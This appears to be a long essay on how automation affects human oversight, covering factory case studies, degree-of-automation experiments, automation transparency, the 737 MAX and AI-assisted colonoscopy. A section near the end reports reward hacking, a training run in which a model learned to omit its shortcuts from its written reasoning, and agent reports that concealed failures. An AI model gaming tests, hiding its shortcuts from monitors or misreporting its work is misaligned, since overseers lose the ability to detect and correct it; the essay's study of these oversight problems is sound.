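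The interviews record what operators thought they lacked, and Nilsson did not test them in an emergency. Even so, Chemitech supports Perby's view better than Zuboff's more hopeful one. Little of what the operators knew about creek water and vacuum reserves would have appeared on a screen unless someone had already thought to measure it. Zuboff's operators did gain knowledge from data, which let them see relationships they could not have sensed, but they started with a physical understanding of the mill. Physical and data-based skills seem to complement each other more than either replaces the other.

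### Who may change the program?

Machine tools are a purer case of a choice between designs. A machinist cutting a metal part decides the path, speed and depth of the cut, and listens for trouble as the tool moves. After the Second World War, engineers developed two ways to automate these machines. In record-playback, a machinist made the first part while a tape recorded the machine's movements, and the machine then repeated them. In numerical control, a programmer worked out the movements from a drawing, usually in an office, and the machine followed the program.

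Noble, in *Forces of Production*, argued that numerical control prevailed partly because it moved decisions off the shop floor. It also had military funding and a technical advantage, since aircraft needed some curved surfaces that no machinist could cut by hand for a tape to record. Science for the People's *Unionized or Computerized* quotes Harley Shaiken, an analyst at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who wrote that eliminating skill was "not inevitable but it is now possible". Shaiken thought managers objected to skill because it interfered with their control over production.

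Programs contained mistakes, however, metal varied, and tools wore down, so somebody still had to stand by the machine. Later models let people edit the program on the spot, and firms disagreed about who should do it. Noble described American managers who reserved editing for programmers and supervisors, and a Norwegian arms factory at Kongsberg where operators did it routinely. An operator without editing rights could still slow the machine or stop it before it ruined a part, but the mistake stayed in the program for the next shift unless the operator persuaded someone in the office to correct it.

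### Two car makers

Toyota gives its assembly workers an unusual power to stop the line. A worker who notices a fault pulls a cord to call a team leader, and the line stops if they can't fix the problem before the car reaches the end of the workstation. Stopping is expensive, which gives managers a strong reason to look for the cause. The principle is older than the company's cars. Sakichi Toyoda, whose family went on to found Toyota, built a loom that stopped by itself when a thread broke, so one person could look after many looms without any of them producing spoiled cloth.

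In the 2010s Toyota also gave some automated work back to people. Mitsuru Kawai, a veteran of the company's forging shops, had workers hammer crankshafts into shape by hand so that they would understand what the machines were doing. They then used what they learned to improve the automated line. Kawai said the practice reduced scrap and made the line much shorter. This is a company's account of its own success, but the reasoning resembles Perby's, since Toyota used manual work to teach its workers and kept the machines for most of the output.

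Tesla learned a similar lesson by accident after designing its Model 3 line in California around very extensive automation. The line fell far behind its production targets, and in 2018 Tesla tore out a complicated network of conveyors and gave more of the work to people. Elon Musk, the chief executive, called the excessive automation a mistake. According to Musk, a robot that laid fibreglass mats on battery packs kept holding up the line, and engineers spent a long time trying to make it faster before anybody asked what the mats were for. The battery team thought they reduced noise, and the noise team thought they prevented fires. Tesla found no audible difference in a test without the mats, so it dropped them. The engineers could repair the robot, but to diagnose the problem they needed to know why the step existed.

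### Bright, Braverman and Zuboff

In the 1950s, long before these cases, James Bright of Harvard Business School studied automated factories and found that advanced machinery often required less skill from its operators than managers assumed. This did not much worry him, because the machinery also spared people exhausting labour. Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) used Bright's findings to argue that employers gained control over workers by building their skill into machinery, and that the workforce, with fewer chances to learn, would become steadily less capable.

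Zuboff argued that effort and skill had always been joined in the worker's body, so a machine that took over the effort tended to take over the skill too. Bright and Braverman were therefore describing two sides of one change. Frederick Taylor's followers, who timed and analysed manual work in the early twentieth century, had transferred workers' skill to management in two steps. Observers first turned what workers knew into explicit rules, and management then took control of the rules. Zuboff thought computers could break this pattern because they made the work itself a matter of handling information, through which workers could develop a different kind of knowledge.

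Braverman and Zuboff disagree about whether employers will allow that to happen. Tiger Creek and the American machine shops seem to fit Braverman's account. Kingstree doesn't, since its managers shared information they had previously kept to themselves, and did so to raise productivity. Braverman could reply that the plant ran with four fewer people per team. Both points can be true, because Braverman was mainly concerned with the position of workers as a class, while oversight depends on what the remaining operators know and are allowed to do.

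Together, the factory studies provide good evidence that the same technology can leave operators with very different amounts of knowledge and authority, but much weaker evidence of how large the effect is. Nobody randomly assigned plants to one approach or the other, and managers who share data probably differ from other managers in many ways. Zuboff, Hettenhaus and Nilsson also do not report how many faults operators caught before and after the change.

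### When the machine learns the tacit part

Who gets to see the data is still a question in recent factory systems. Myers studied a company that began installing a digital monitoring system in its machine shop in 2018. A tablet at each connected machine showed the time taken per part, the hourly output and the share of time the machine was in use. Managers and engineers had a dashboard covering every machine, which the company displayed on large monitors in the chief executive's office and the engineering office. Machinists could see the tablets too, but Myers describes the system as largely a tool for managers. A machinist could see from the tablet that output had dropped, but the figures would be less help in working out whether the cause was a worn tool, a bad program or a difficult batch of metal.

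AI changes Taylor's two steps more fundamentally. With older automation, somebody had to extract the rules of a job before a computer could follow them. Jarrahi points out that machine learning can pick up aspects of tacit knowledge, the kind people acquire through long practice and can't easily explain. An employer can then automate a skill without anyone making it explicit. Taylor's method took knowledge away from workers but left a written version that people could read, teach and dispute. A trained neural network may leave no such version, so if the operators' skill fades, neither they nor their managers will have a usable account of how the job was done.

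Each time the operators of ENEOS's distillation column adjusted a valve, they saw a little of how the column responded. The AI has taken over that regular practice. Perby's argument implies that the operators will gradually find it harder to tell a faulty level sensor from a real rise in the liquid. ENEOS could test this with its simulator. Twice a year, its engineers could simulate a hidden sensor fault, ask each operator to find the cause and bring the level down by hand, and compare those who ran the column before the AI arrived with those who came after.

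## At what degree of automation do people stop coping with failures?

For decades, human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have run tests like the one suggested for ENEOS. They give people an automated aid in a simulator, let them get used to it, and then make it fail. Since about 1990, some have compared aids with different degrees of automation to see whether people cope worse with failures as the degree rises. The degree of automation is how much of a task, from gathering information to carrying out an action, the machine does.

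In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues expect more automation to improve performance while the machine works and worsen it when the machine fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. Three of them were on the team that tested the idea in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments.

### Ranking eighteen experiments

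The experiments were hard to combine because one measured the seconds people took to find a fault, another measured the share of decisions they got right, and few reported the size of their effects in a standard form. The team therefore ranked the aids in each experiment twice, first by degree of automation and then by how well people did with them. Two aids tied on performance unless the difference between them was statistically significant.

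Kendall's tau measures how well two such rankings agree. Suppose an experiment compares aids A, B and C, in rising order of automation. Tau is +1 if people do significantly better with each step up, and −1 if they do significantly worse. If A and B tie and C is worse than both, people do worse with the more automated aid in two of the three pairs, and the third pair is a tie. Corrected for the tie, tau is −2 / √(3 × 2), or about −0.82.

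The team averaged tau across the experiments that had measured each outcome:

| Outcome as automation increases | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance, with the aid working | 16 | +0.51 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

Return-to-manual performance is how well people do the task themselves after the automation fails. Situation awareness means knowing the current state of a system, what it means and where it is heading. The team counted situation awareness as poor if people followed wrong advice, missed a problem that the aid had failed to flag, or did badly when asked about the state of the system.

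The benefit is better established than the harm. Return-to-manual performance fell with more automation in five of the nine experiments, barely changed in three and improved in one. The average tau of −0.34 was statistically significant (p = 0.03) in a test for harm alone. A test for an effect in either direction would have given about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Tau measures only how consistently performance falls as automation rises, so an experiment can score −1 whether people lost two seconds or two minutes.

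### A boundary between analysis and action

The team then looked for a point at which the harm became worse. It split the four-stage scale of automation between analysing information and choosing an action. In the six experiments that compared aids on both sides of this split, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for return-to-manual performance, far worse than the −0.34 overall.

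The proposed explanation was that people who choose an action themselves keep better track of the situation, much as people remember words they have produced better than words they have read. The team therefore advised letting people keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions wherever they may have to take over. It also rejected the popular advice that a medium level of automation is best, because each increase seemed to add some risk.

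The −0.90 figure has been influential, but it rests on very little evidence. Only two of the six experiments measured return-to-manual performance. Those two, with taus of −0.82 and −1, came from Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin, to which two members of the meta-analysis team belonged. The other seven experiments in the return-to-manual average have a mean tau of only about −0.17. The team also found the boundary by searching results it already had, which is a reasonable way to form a hypothesis but doesn't test it.

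### One of the two experiments

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 56 engineering students to look after a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. The system normally ran by itself, but a valve could leak or jam, or a sensor could fail. When an alarm sounded, the student had to find the cause and order the right repair. The repair took a minute, during which the student had to keep the oxygen and other readings within range by hand.

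One group worked without help throughout. The second group's aid diagnosed the fault, the third's also listed what to do about it, and the fourth's carried out the whole list once the student confirmed. Everyone began with a 40-minute block of manual work. The aided groups then used their aids for three blocks and returned to manual work in the fifth.

The most automated aid gave the best results while it worked. Students using it ordered the correct repair after an average of 21 seconds, compared with about 28 seconds for the other two aided groups, and oxygen levels were out of range for less time. They were faster partly because they checked less. To confirm the most complex diagnoses, students had to try a control action and watch its effect, and those with the most automated aid tended to skip this step.

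When the aids were withdrawn, all three groups diagnosed faults as accurately as before, and faster. The students who had carried out the actions themselves had also become better at keeping the oxygen in range. Those whose aid had acted for them did slightly worse than in their first block. Manzey and colleagues call these signs of harm "weak", and found a statistically significant difference when they combined the two less automated groups and compared them with the third.

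This result doesn't fit the boundary very well. Crossing the boundary, from a diagnosis to a recommended list of actions, made no detectable difference to manual performance. Performance dropped one stage later, when the aid began to carry out the actions. The experiment's tau of −0.82 reflects this pattern, with two aids tied and the third worse. The boundary calculation still includes the experiment because its aids lay on both sides.

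A simpler explanation is that people don't get better at something they have stopped doing. The students kept practising diagnosis by checking the aid's output, and they didn't get worse at it. The one group that stopped controlling the oxygen by hand was also the only group that didn't improve at it.

### When the aid is wrong

Manzey and colleagues also tested what happens when an aid gives a wrong answer that looks like all its others. AI systems fail this way more often than they stop working, and the failure is less obvious. Near the end of the last aided block, each aid gave its first wrong diagnosis. The experimenters had warned the students that the aid was imperfect and told them to check it.

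The wrong diagnosis misled 43% of the students whose aid only diagnosed faults, 50% of those whose aid also listed actions, and 36% of those whose aid acted for them. With 14 students in each group, these differences could easily be chance, so leaving the choice of action to people gave them no visible protection against a bad diagnosis. In the group that had never had an aid, 13 of 14 students diagnosed the same fault correctly.

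Of the 18 students who followed the wrong advice, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. They spent no longer on each reading than usual, whereas the students who caught the error slowed down when the numbers didn't fit. Manzey and colleagues suspected a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect, in which people check information without taking it in. A supervisor who saw only a log of opened screens would have thought these 11 students had checked carefully.

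A second experiment with 88 students, run partly to examine this effect, found evidence of three routes to the same mistake. Some people check too little, some look without taking the information in, and others see the contradiction but trust the aid anyway. Seeing the aid fail also affected people more than seeing it work well.

Other experiments do suggest that an aid's errors are more harmful when it recommends actions than when it only gives information. Manzey and colleagues describe one by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots had to deal with ice on the aircraft. One aid told them whether the ice was on the wing or the tail, and another also recommended a response. When the information was wrong, both aids made the pilots' decisions worse than having no aid, but the aid that recommended a response did more harm. In Rovira and colleagues' study of military command decisions, bad advice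 was also most harmful when the aid named a single best option.

### Do experienced operators behave differently?

Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology doubted that any of this applied to people running a real plant. Students had taken part in all but four of the 18 experiments, and only three tested professionals on a realistic version of their work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning questioned why design guidance was still based on a model with such doubtful predictive value.

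*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) offers better evidence on experienced operators than most studies. Licensed crews followed realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. The experiment compared a manual condition with three degrees of automation in a computerised system that helped crews through the procedures. Crews did not cope detectably worse with failures at higher degrees of automation, and their workload did not fall. Their situation awareness rose with automation, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts a fall.

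Jamieson and Skraaning reanalysed this study and three other simulator studies in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. An earlier experiment on automated procedures also found no effect on how well people handled failures, or on their awareness or workload, although they did routine work more efficiently. Its participants were mostly engineers working alone, so it is weaker evidence about licensed crews. In another study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when something failed. Jamieson and Skraaning expected operators to lose track of the process. A search of the records found 17 probable cases, but expert examination of them did not show the expected loss of performance.

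The remaining study raises the more basic problem of how to measure the degree of automation. Specialists had sorted six realistic scenarios into high and low automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the sorting from records of what the automatic devices had done. They counted the devices' actions, added up their active time, and tried subtracting the operators' manual work. Almost any classification was possible, depending on the formula. A laboratory can compare three versions of one aid, but a power plant has hundreds of automatic devices doing different things at once. The lumberjack effect is of little use to designers if nobody can tell which of two real arrangements is more automated.

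### The wrong failure?

Wickens and colleagues replied that the nuclear experiment had not properly tested the effect, because the aid never failed. A valve did not close while the crews were testing the plant's pressure relief system, but the computerised procedures kept working. A more capable aid could well help people deal with a broken valve. A proper test would have made the aid itself stop working or give the crew a wrong step.

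This is a fair defence of the lumberjack effect, but people who oversee AI also have to notice trouble in the underlying process. In the earlier distillation column example, a sensor failed, not the AI. The nuclear experiment is relevant to that kind of failure, even if it can't show how crews would cope with a wrong instruction.

Wickens and colleagues also doubted that awareness had risen, because the experiment measured it by asking operators how important various plant readings were. An operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open, which is what they would need to know in an emergency. Jamieson and Skraaning had anticipated some of this criticism, and pointed out that the measure had responded to differences between scenarios and worked well in another experiment at the same laboratory. Neither result shows that it measures awareness of the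 plant's changing state.

The experiment also had only eight crews. With so few, a simple comparison of two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large. The experiment could easily have missed a smaller loss that still mattered for safety. It did not measure routine performance either, so it could not show whether crews had traded one kind of performance for the other.

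The operators' own ratings fitted the lumberjack effect better than their performance did. At higher degrees of automation, they reported more trouble cooperating with the system and staying in the loop. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because performance had not changed. Wickens and colleagues thought the ratings deserved more weight because the questions came closest to what the experiment was about. Experienced operators may notice that they are falling out of the loop before their performance suffers, but they may also just dislike a system that takes over their work.

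Neither side has much evidence on professionals taking over from failed automation. Jamieson and Skraaning's table covers six experiments in realistic settings, but only two have an entry for return-to-manual performance. Both entries, one for the early experiment with engineers and one for a study of air traffic controllers, are zero. Two results are too few to show that experience protects people, and the case of the pilots who followed bad advice about ice suggests that it doesn't always.

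### Tests since the dispute

In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) compared aids on opposite sides of the boundary, using a much larger group of 204 students. The students directed simulated air traffic and had to keep aircraft from coming too close to each other. For half of them, the aid highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided whether they would conflict. For the other half, the aid moved one of the aircraft itself. Each aid missed six of the 30 conflicts.

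The students with the more automated aid caught about as many of the missed conflicts as the others, but took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve them. An aircraft flying at 510 knots covers about 1.7 nautical miles in that time, a third of the five-mile separation the students had to maintain. The delay supports the lumberjack effect, but doesn't show where the boundary lies. The less automated aid only analysed information and the other carried out actions, so the extra delay could have come from either of the last two stages.

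Keeping people involved also has a drawback. With both aids, students were less likely to catch a missed conflict after reporting a heavier workload than usual for them. An employer that leaves people more of the work but gives them no more time to do it could lose some of the benefit.

*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing the boundary. In the study, 142 students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission, with and without a recommendation. Some also saw the system's calculations, which were sometimes wrong. Students chose the better vehicle 89% of the time with recommendations and 85% without, even though about one recommendation in six was wrong. Those who saw the calculations were slightly better at judging whether the calculations were accurate when they had no recommendation (94% against 93%).

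The recommendation made people only very slightly less critical, as the boundary would predict, and their decisions still improved. But the students never had to take over from a failed system, and they learned after every mission whether they had chosen correctly. People who oversee AI at work often find out whether they chose correctly much later, if at all, and may have less reason to stay critical.

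These experiments also used students, so they don't answer Jamieson and Skraaning's objection. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes a test closer to professional work, in which 450 nursing students used an AI aid. The aid made their performance slightly better or much worse. The test was designed to show how people perform with AI that does well or badly, not how much of the task the AI should take over.

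### Informating on either side of the boundary

Neither the boundary nor the four-stage scale it comes from separates informating from automating. Even the least automated aid in the space-capsule experiment identified the fault for the student. An informating aid might have plotted the oxygen level against the flow through each valve and left the student to work out which valve was leaking. None of the three aids did this, so we can't tell from the experiment whether an informating aid would have prevented the errors.

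The experiments give stronger support for letting people do some of the work than for any particular limit on automation. If a software firm wants its programmers to be able to take over from a coding agent, it would be unwise to have the agent write every repair, even if the programmers choose which repairs to make. If the firm also wants them to catch a wrong diagnosis, they need practice finding faults from the evidence before they see the agent's answer.

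Timescale also matters. Manzey's students used their aids for two hours and opened more than 90% of the readings they needed for checking. They kept their skill at diagnosis, but they were still practicing it on almost every fault. An operator who accepts an AI's diagnoses for two years, checking fewer of them as trust grows, gets much less practice.

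## Does showing people how an automated system works help them correct it?

In Manzey's experiment, many of the students who followed an automated aid's wrong diagnosis had already opened every reading that contradicted it. They could see the condition of the space capsule, but not how the aid had reached its diagnosis. One remedy is to show people more about what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. Engineers call this transparency, but they also use the word for a nearly opposite aim.

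Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, call the two aims "seeing-into" and "seeing-through". A system built for seeing-into shows operators its goals, its current actions and their effects, while one built for seeing-through works so smoothly that people forget it is there. For example, someone steering a robot arm on the seabed wants to feel that they are gripping the pipe themselves, and doesn't want to read about the software in between.

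Hiding the automation is often sensible. Electronic stability control corrects a car's skid without telling the driver, and saves thousands of lives a year. A driver mid-skid would gain little from a display explaining the correction. Hidden automation becomes dangerous when it fails and somebody has to correct it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus model. A new airframe would have been extremely expensive, so the company fitted the old one with larger, more efficient engines, which had to sit further forward and higher up. This made pilots more likely to point the nose too steeply upwards after take-off and risk a stall, in which the wings lose lift. Boeing wanted the aircraft to fly like earlier 737s, partly because retraining pilots is costly, so it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If a sensor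 showed that the nose was too high while the pilots were flying by hand, MCAS pushed it down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

A Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019 both crashed after a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was far too high. MCAS relied on that sensor alone, so it pushed the nose down. When the pilots brought the nose back up, MCAS pushed it down again. To stop this permanently, the pilots had to realise that software was moving the stabiliser and cut the power to the stabiliser's motor.

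The Lion Air crew were paying attention and could tell something was badly wrong, but the problem was hard for them to diagnose. Boeing had left MCAS out of both the flight manual and the training for pilots moving to the new model, and nothing in the cockpit showed when it was active.

Boeing had chosen to hide MCAS. According to Skraaning and colleagues, the company had considered a light to warn of an MCAS failure but later merged it with the warning for a broader system. In company emails, staff called for MCAS to be removed from the manual, and minutes recorded a warning that presenting it as a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". The proposed light might not have helped much, because it would have signalled a failure of MCAS, and in both crashes the software was working as designed, but from a false reading. Pilots would have learned more from a light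 that came on whenever MCAS moved the stabiliser.

Knowing about the system was not enough either. Boeing had told airlines about MCAS before the second of the two crashes, which together killed 346 people. Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report indicates that the crew cut power to the stabiliser motor but couldn't move the stabiliser by hand. They then apparently switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. They had probably identified the cause, or come close, but lacked a workable way to act on it in time.

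Skraaning and colleagues allow that hiding automation may sometimes be acceptable. They suggest that a hidden MCAS might have been safe if it had compared several sensors before acting. That is plausible, but it requires designers to foresee every failure that matters, and Bainbridge gave good reasons to doubt that they can.

### Revealing displays in a nuclear control room

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested the opposite approach on licensed crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear plant. Their first two experiments concerned small automatic devices that each control one part of the plant. An interlock, for example, might prevent a pump from starting while a valve is closed. An operator who doesn't know the interlock is active may think the pump is broken.

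In the first experiment, the new displays showed each device's activity next to the equipment it controlled, and operators could open further displays to follow a device closely. The second experiment also gave them spoken messages. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, report that this kind of display helped crews respond faster to minor and major disturbances. Crews also detected more deviations in the process, achieved more of their goals, and found the work less complex.

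Operators rated their awareness of the situation higher when spoken messages explained why equipment had failed, but not when the messages only named the equipment. These self-ratings may reflect confidence more than awareness, but the explanation does give operators part of the diagnosis.

In the third experiment, the automation behaved more like an AI agent. It carried out the procedures for starting up the whole plant from cold while the crews watched and stepped in when something interrupted it. Some of the time, extra displays showed them which part of the sequence was under way, what the automation had done, what it would do next, and any alerts. At other times, they had to work this out from the plant's readings. The displays made no detectable difference to the crews' awareness, workload or how well they achieved their goals. With the displays, crews detected fewer process deviations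 and checked fewer readings.

Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the crews struggled to watch the plant and the automation at once, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. The third experiment is the most relevant to AI agents and the least encouraging. But it differed from the others in both the kind of automation and the place where the information appeared, so we can't tell which of these caused the trouble. If the place matters, showing the AI's latest adjustment on the operators' picture of the valve would make the AI at ENEOS's distillation column easier to oversee. With a separate window, operators would have to choose between watching the AI and watching the liquid.

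### What the military studies found

Military researchers have run more of these experiments than anyone else, many of them using a scheme called Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes its three levels. At the first, people see an agent's goals and proposed actions. The second adds its reasoning, and the third adds its predictions and how uncertain they are. In one kind of task, an agent proposes a plan for defending a base with uncrewed vehicles. At the first level, participants see which vehicles would go where. At the third, they also see why the agent chose those vehicles, how the plan is likely to turn out, and where it might go wrong.

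Skraaning and colleagues found the results inconsistent. More information sometimes improved performance and trust, but performance did not always rise from one level to the next. Effects on workload were mostly weak or absent, and the few improvements in awareness were small. Researchers had also interpreted the scheme differently, even within the laboratory that invented it, so a fact that appeared at the second level in one experiment might appear at the third in another. The studies can't show much about which level people need if the contents of each level vary between experiments.

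Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experimental studies, about half of them military, and found a clearer pattern when they grouped the studies by what participants had to do.

| Participants' task | Studies | Effect of showing more |
|---|---|---|
| Judge an agent's proposals | 6 | Usually more correct decisions, with no extra workload |
| Supervise and step in | 5 | Mostly better performance, except with the plant-wide automation |
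| Only watch | 6 | Unclear, as only one study measured performance |

The evidence for a benefit is most convincing where people had a specific proposal to accept or reject. They could use the extra information at once, whereas someone who only watches has to remember it in case it becomes useful. The smallest of the 17 studies had only ten participants, and twelve used people who were not experts in the task. Experience doesn't seem to remove the benefit, though. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* notes that studies of experts in more realistic tasks have generally found improvements too. It adds that experts at work often supervise a whole system rather than judge isolated proposals, so the best evidence doesn't come from the task they do most often.

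### Too much to read

The displays in these studies added only a few symbols, some text or an extra screen, and only two of the studies that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed found that this increased workload. The record left by an AI agent takes far more work to follow. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* lists what an overseer may have to follow: the agent's written reasoning, its plans, the software tools it uses, the instructions it gives them, and its exchanges with other components. Some of this material can change or disappear while the agent is working. In practice, an overseer may be unable to find out even why the agent changed its plan.

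Suppose an agent produces 100,000 words of reasoning and results in an hour. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need almost seven hours to read them. A firm that keeps the complete log could truthfully say that every step was open to inspection, though nobody would have time to inspect the whole log.

A summary would be quicker to read, but the overseer would have to trust that it included the step that went wrong. Skraaning and colleagues propose a compromise they call "translucent" automation, which would give operators enough information to judge a system's decisions without fully understanding how it works. They found no established method for designing it. A sensible designer might start with the decisions an operator may have to make and work out which facts each one requires. An operator deciding whether to take over the distillation column needs to know that the reported level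 conflicts with the flows, but does not need to see the thousand calculations in which everything agreed.

### Explanations that persuade

People may also read and understand an explanation, then agree with the system too readily. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, had people steer a simulated ship to avoid collisions, with advice from an imperfect aid. In one experiment, instructions given beforehand explained which features of the situation the aid used. This made people follow the advice more often, and they did better at the task. In a second experiment, showing the aid's confidence beside each recommendation brought no benefit. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* also found no benefit from showing confidence. That is disappointing, because people ought to be able to use an accurate confidence figure to decide which recommendations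 to check.

The ship experiment fits a broader pattern. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues in which transparency greatly improved accuracy, moderately improved speed and made people more aware of the situation. Transparency also made them depend more on the automation.

Depending more on automation that is usually right improves overall accuracy, but it can still lower the share of its errors that people catch. Suppose an aid makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. Without explanations, people accept 80% of the right ones and reject 60% of the wrong ones, so they decide correctly 780 times. With explanations, they accept 95% of the right ones but reject only 40% of the wrong ones, so they decide correctly 895 times. An experimenter who reported only overall accuracy would call the explanations a success,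 even though people now follow 60 wrong recommendations instead of 40.

This doesn't usually happen in experiments. In several of the studies that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, people got better at both rejecting wrong proposals and accepting right ones. But *Transparent Automated Advice* cites research in which transparency made people's use of advice less accurate by biasing them towards agreeing. Researchers have also tested explanations on clinicians, for whom following wrong advice can do far more harm than ignoring good advice. Any such test needs a separate figure for the share of wrong advice that people reject.

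Generative AI's explanations persuade people more easily because they are so well written. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites studies in which people took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Many explanations are also simplifications produced after the fact. Skraaning and colleagues describe how a neural network's explanation may come from a simplified model of the AI rather than from the AI itself. Such a simplification can be right about most decisions but wrong about the unusual one that an overseer most needs to question.

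Some explanations are easier to test than others. If an AI at the distillation column reports that it is closing a valve because the liquid level has fallen to 30%, an operator can compare that figure with the flows. If it reports only that it is 95% confident and relied mainly on the level sensor, the operator has a reason to agree but very little to check.

### Records that leave out what the system did

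Many AI models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers search this text for signs of trouble. One kind of trouble is reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a good score in training without doing the task as intended. For example, a model asked to write a program might write one that recognises the test questions and returns the expected answers.

This written reasoning can easily become less useful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

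Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's safety report. In a run with a penalty on the model's reasoning, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the model's solutions that suggested shortcuts became 26% more common. Someone who judged the run by the reasoning alone would have thought the model was taking fewer shortcuts. In a similar run without the penalty, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The penalized run was small and not part of any released model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

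The result makes sense because training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, and the model could avoid this penalty by leaving shortcuts out of its reasoning, whether or not it took them. Google gives the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

A perfectly attentive reviewer who relied on the model to mention its shortcuts could have found at most 88.8% of them at the start of the run and 63.6% at the end. More careful reading could not have prevented this drop, because the evidence was no longer in the text. If shortcuts also became 26% more common, as the solutions suggest, the number this reviewer missed would have roughly quadrupled.

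Overseers therefore need some evidence that doesn't come from the AI. At the distillation column, a position sensor shows how far the valve opened. In an office, the bank's statement shows whether a payment went out. Coding agents' reports on their own work need the same kind of check, since *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research on agent reports that concealed failures.

### When the workers are the ones on display

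Data about people can deteriorate in a similar way when somebody uses it against them. The foremen in Zuboff's book manipulated the figures their superiors would see. In the passages Burton-Jones collects from the book, they did not trust managers to interpret the figures correctly and doubted that they could explain them well enough themselves, which suggests that their motives went beyond laziness or dishonesty. Some workers treated surveillance as a challenge and tried to get things past the system.

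Managers kept relying on the figures, though many had reason to doubt them. Zuboff thought this was because the figures met their need for certainty. Foremen who had "black-and-white" information on a screen were also less inclined to verify it or ask why a worker had done something. One person in the book complained that the system "can't give you the heartbeat of the plant". Managers who stop visiting the floor can't easily notice when the data no longer match what happens there.

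Some workers liked the arrangement. One preferred a foreman's "invisible presence" on the system to dealing with him in person. Zuboff also found that when people accepted the data as true, they could stop arguing about what had happened and work on a solution. The harm came mainly from using the data for control, which gave people a reason to hide problems that managers would need to know about.

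Firms that oversee AI may repeat this mistake with their reviewers. Software can easily record how long a reviewer spends on each case, which screens they open and how often they overrule the AI. If managers reward speed, reviewers will hurry. If managers insist that reviewers open every document, they will do so whether or not they take in the contents. Even test cases with known answers could mislead managers if reviewers fear punishment for missing an error, since they might learn to recognise the tests and concentrate on those.

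The AI may also learn from this record. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns of a feedback loop in which training reinforces poor oversight. If a reviewer approves a bad decision to meet a daily target, and the developer uses that approval in training as an example of good work, the next version of the AI will be more likely to make the same decision.

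## Do doctors lose skill when AI does part of the looking?

Laboratory experiments with displays and explanations usually end within hours or days, too soon to show whether people lose skill by using AI at work. Colonoscopy offers a longer test, because some clinics use AI for some patients and not for others. A doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software draws a box on the video around anything that resembles a growth. The doctor still steers the camera, decides which boxes mark real growths, and removes those growths.

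### The Polish study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced this kind of software in late 2021. The centres were in a trial that switched the AI on or off by date, so the same doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the change, to give doctors time to get used to the software.

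The study's main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Before they started using AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies, or 28.4%. Afterwards, with the AI switched off, the figure was 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

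The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience. According to Fortune (2025), the result surprised Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study and suspected that the doctors had come to rely too much on the AI.

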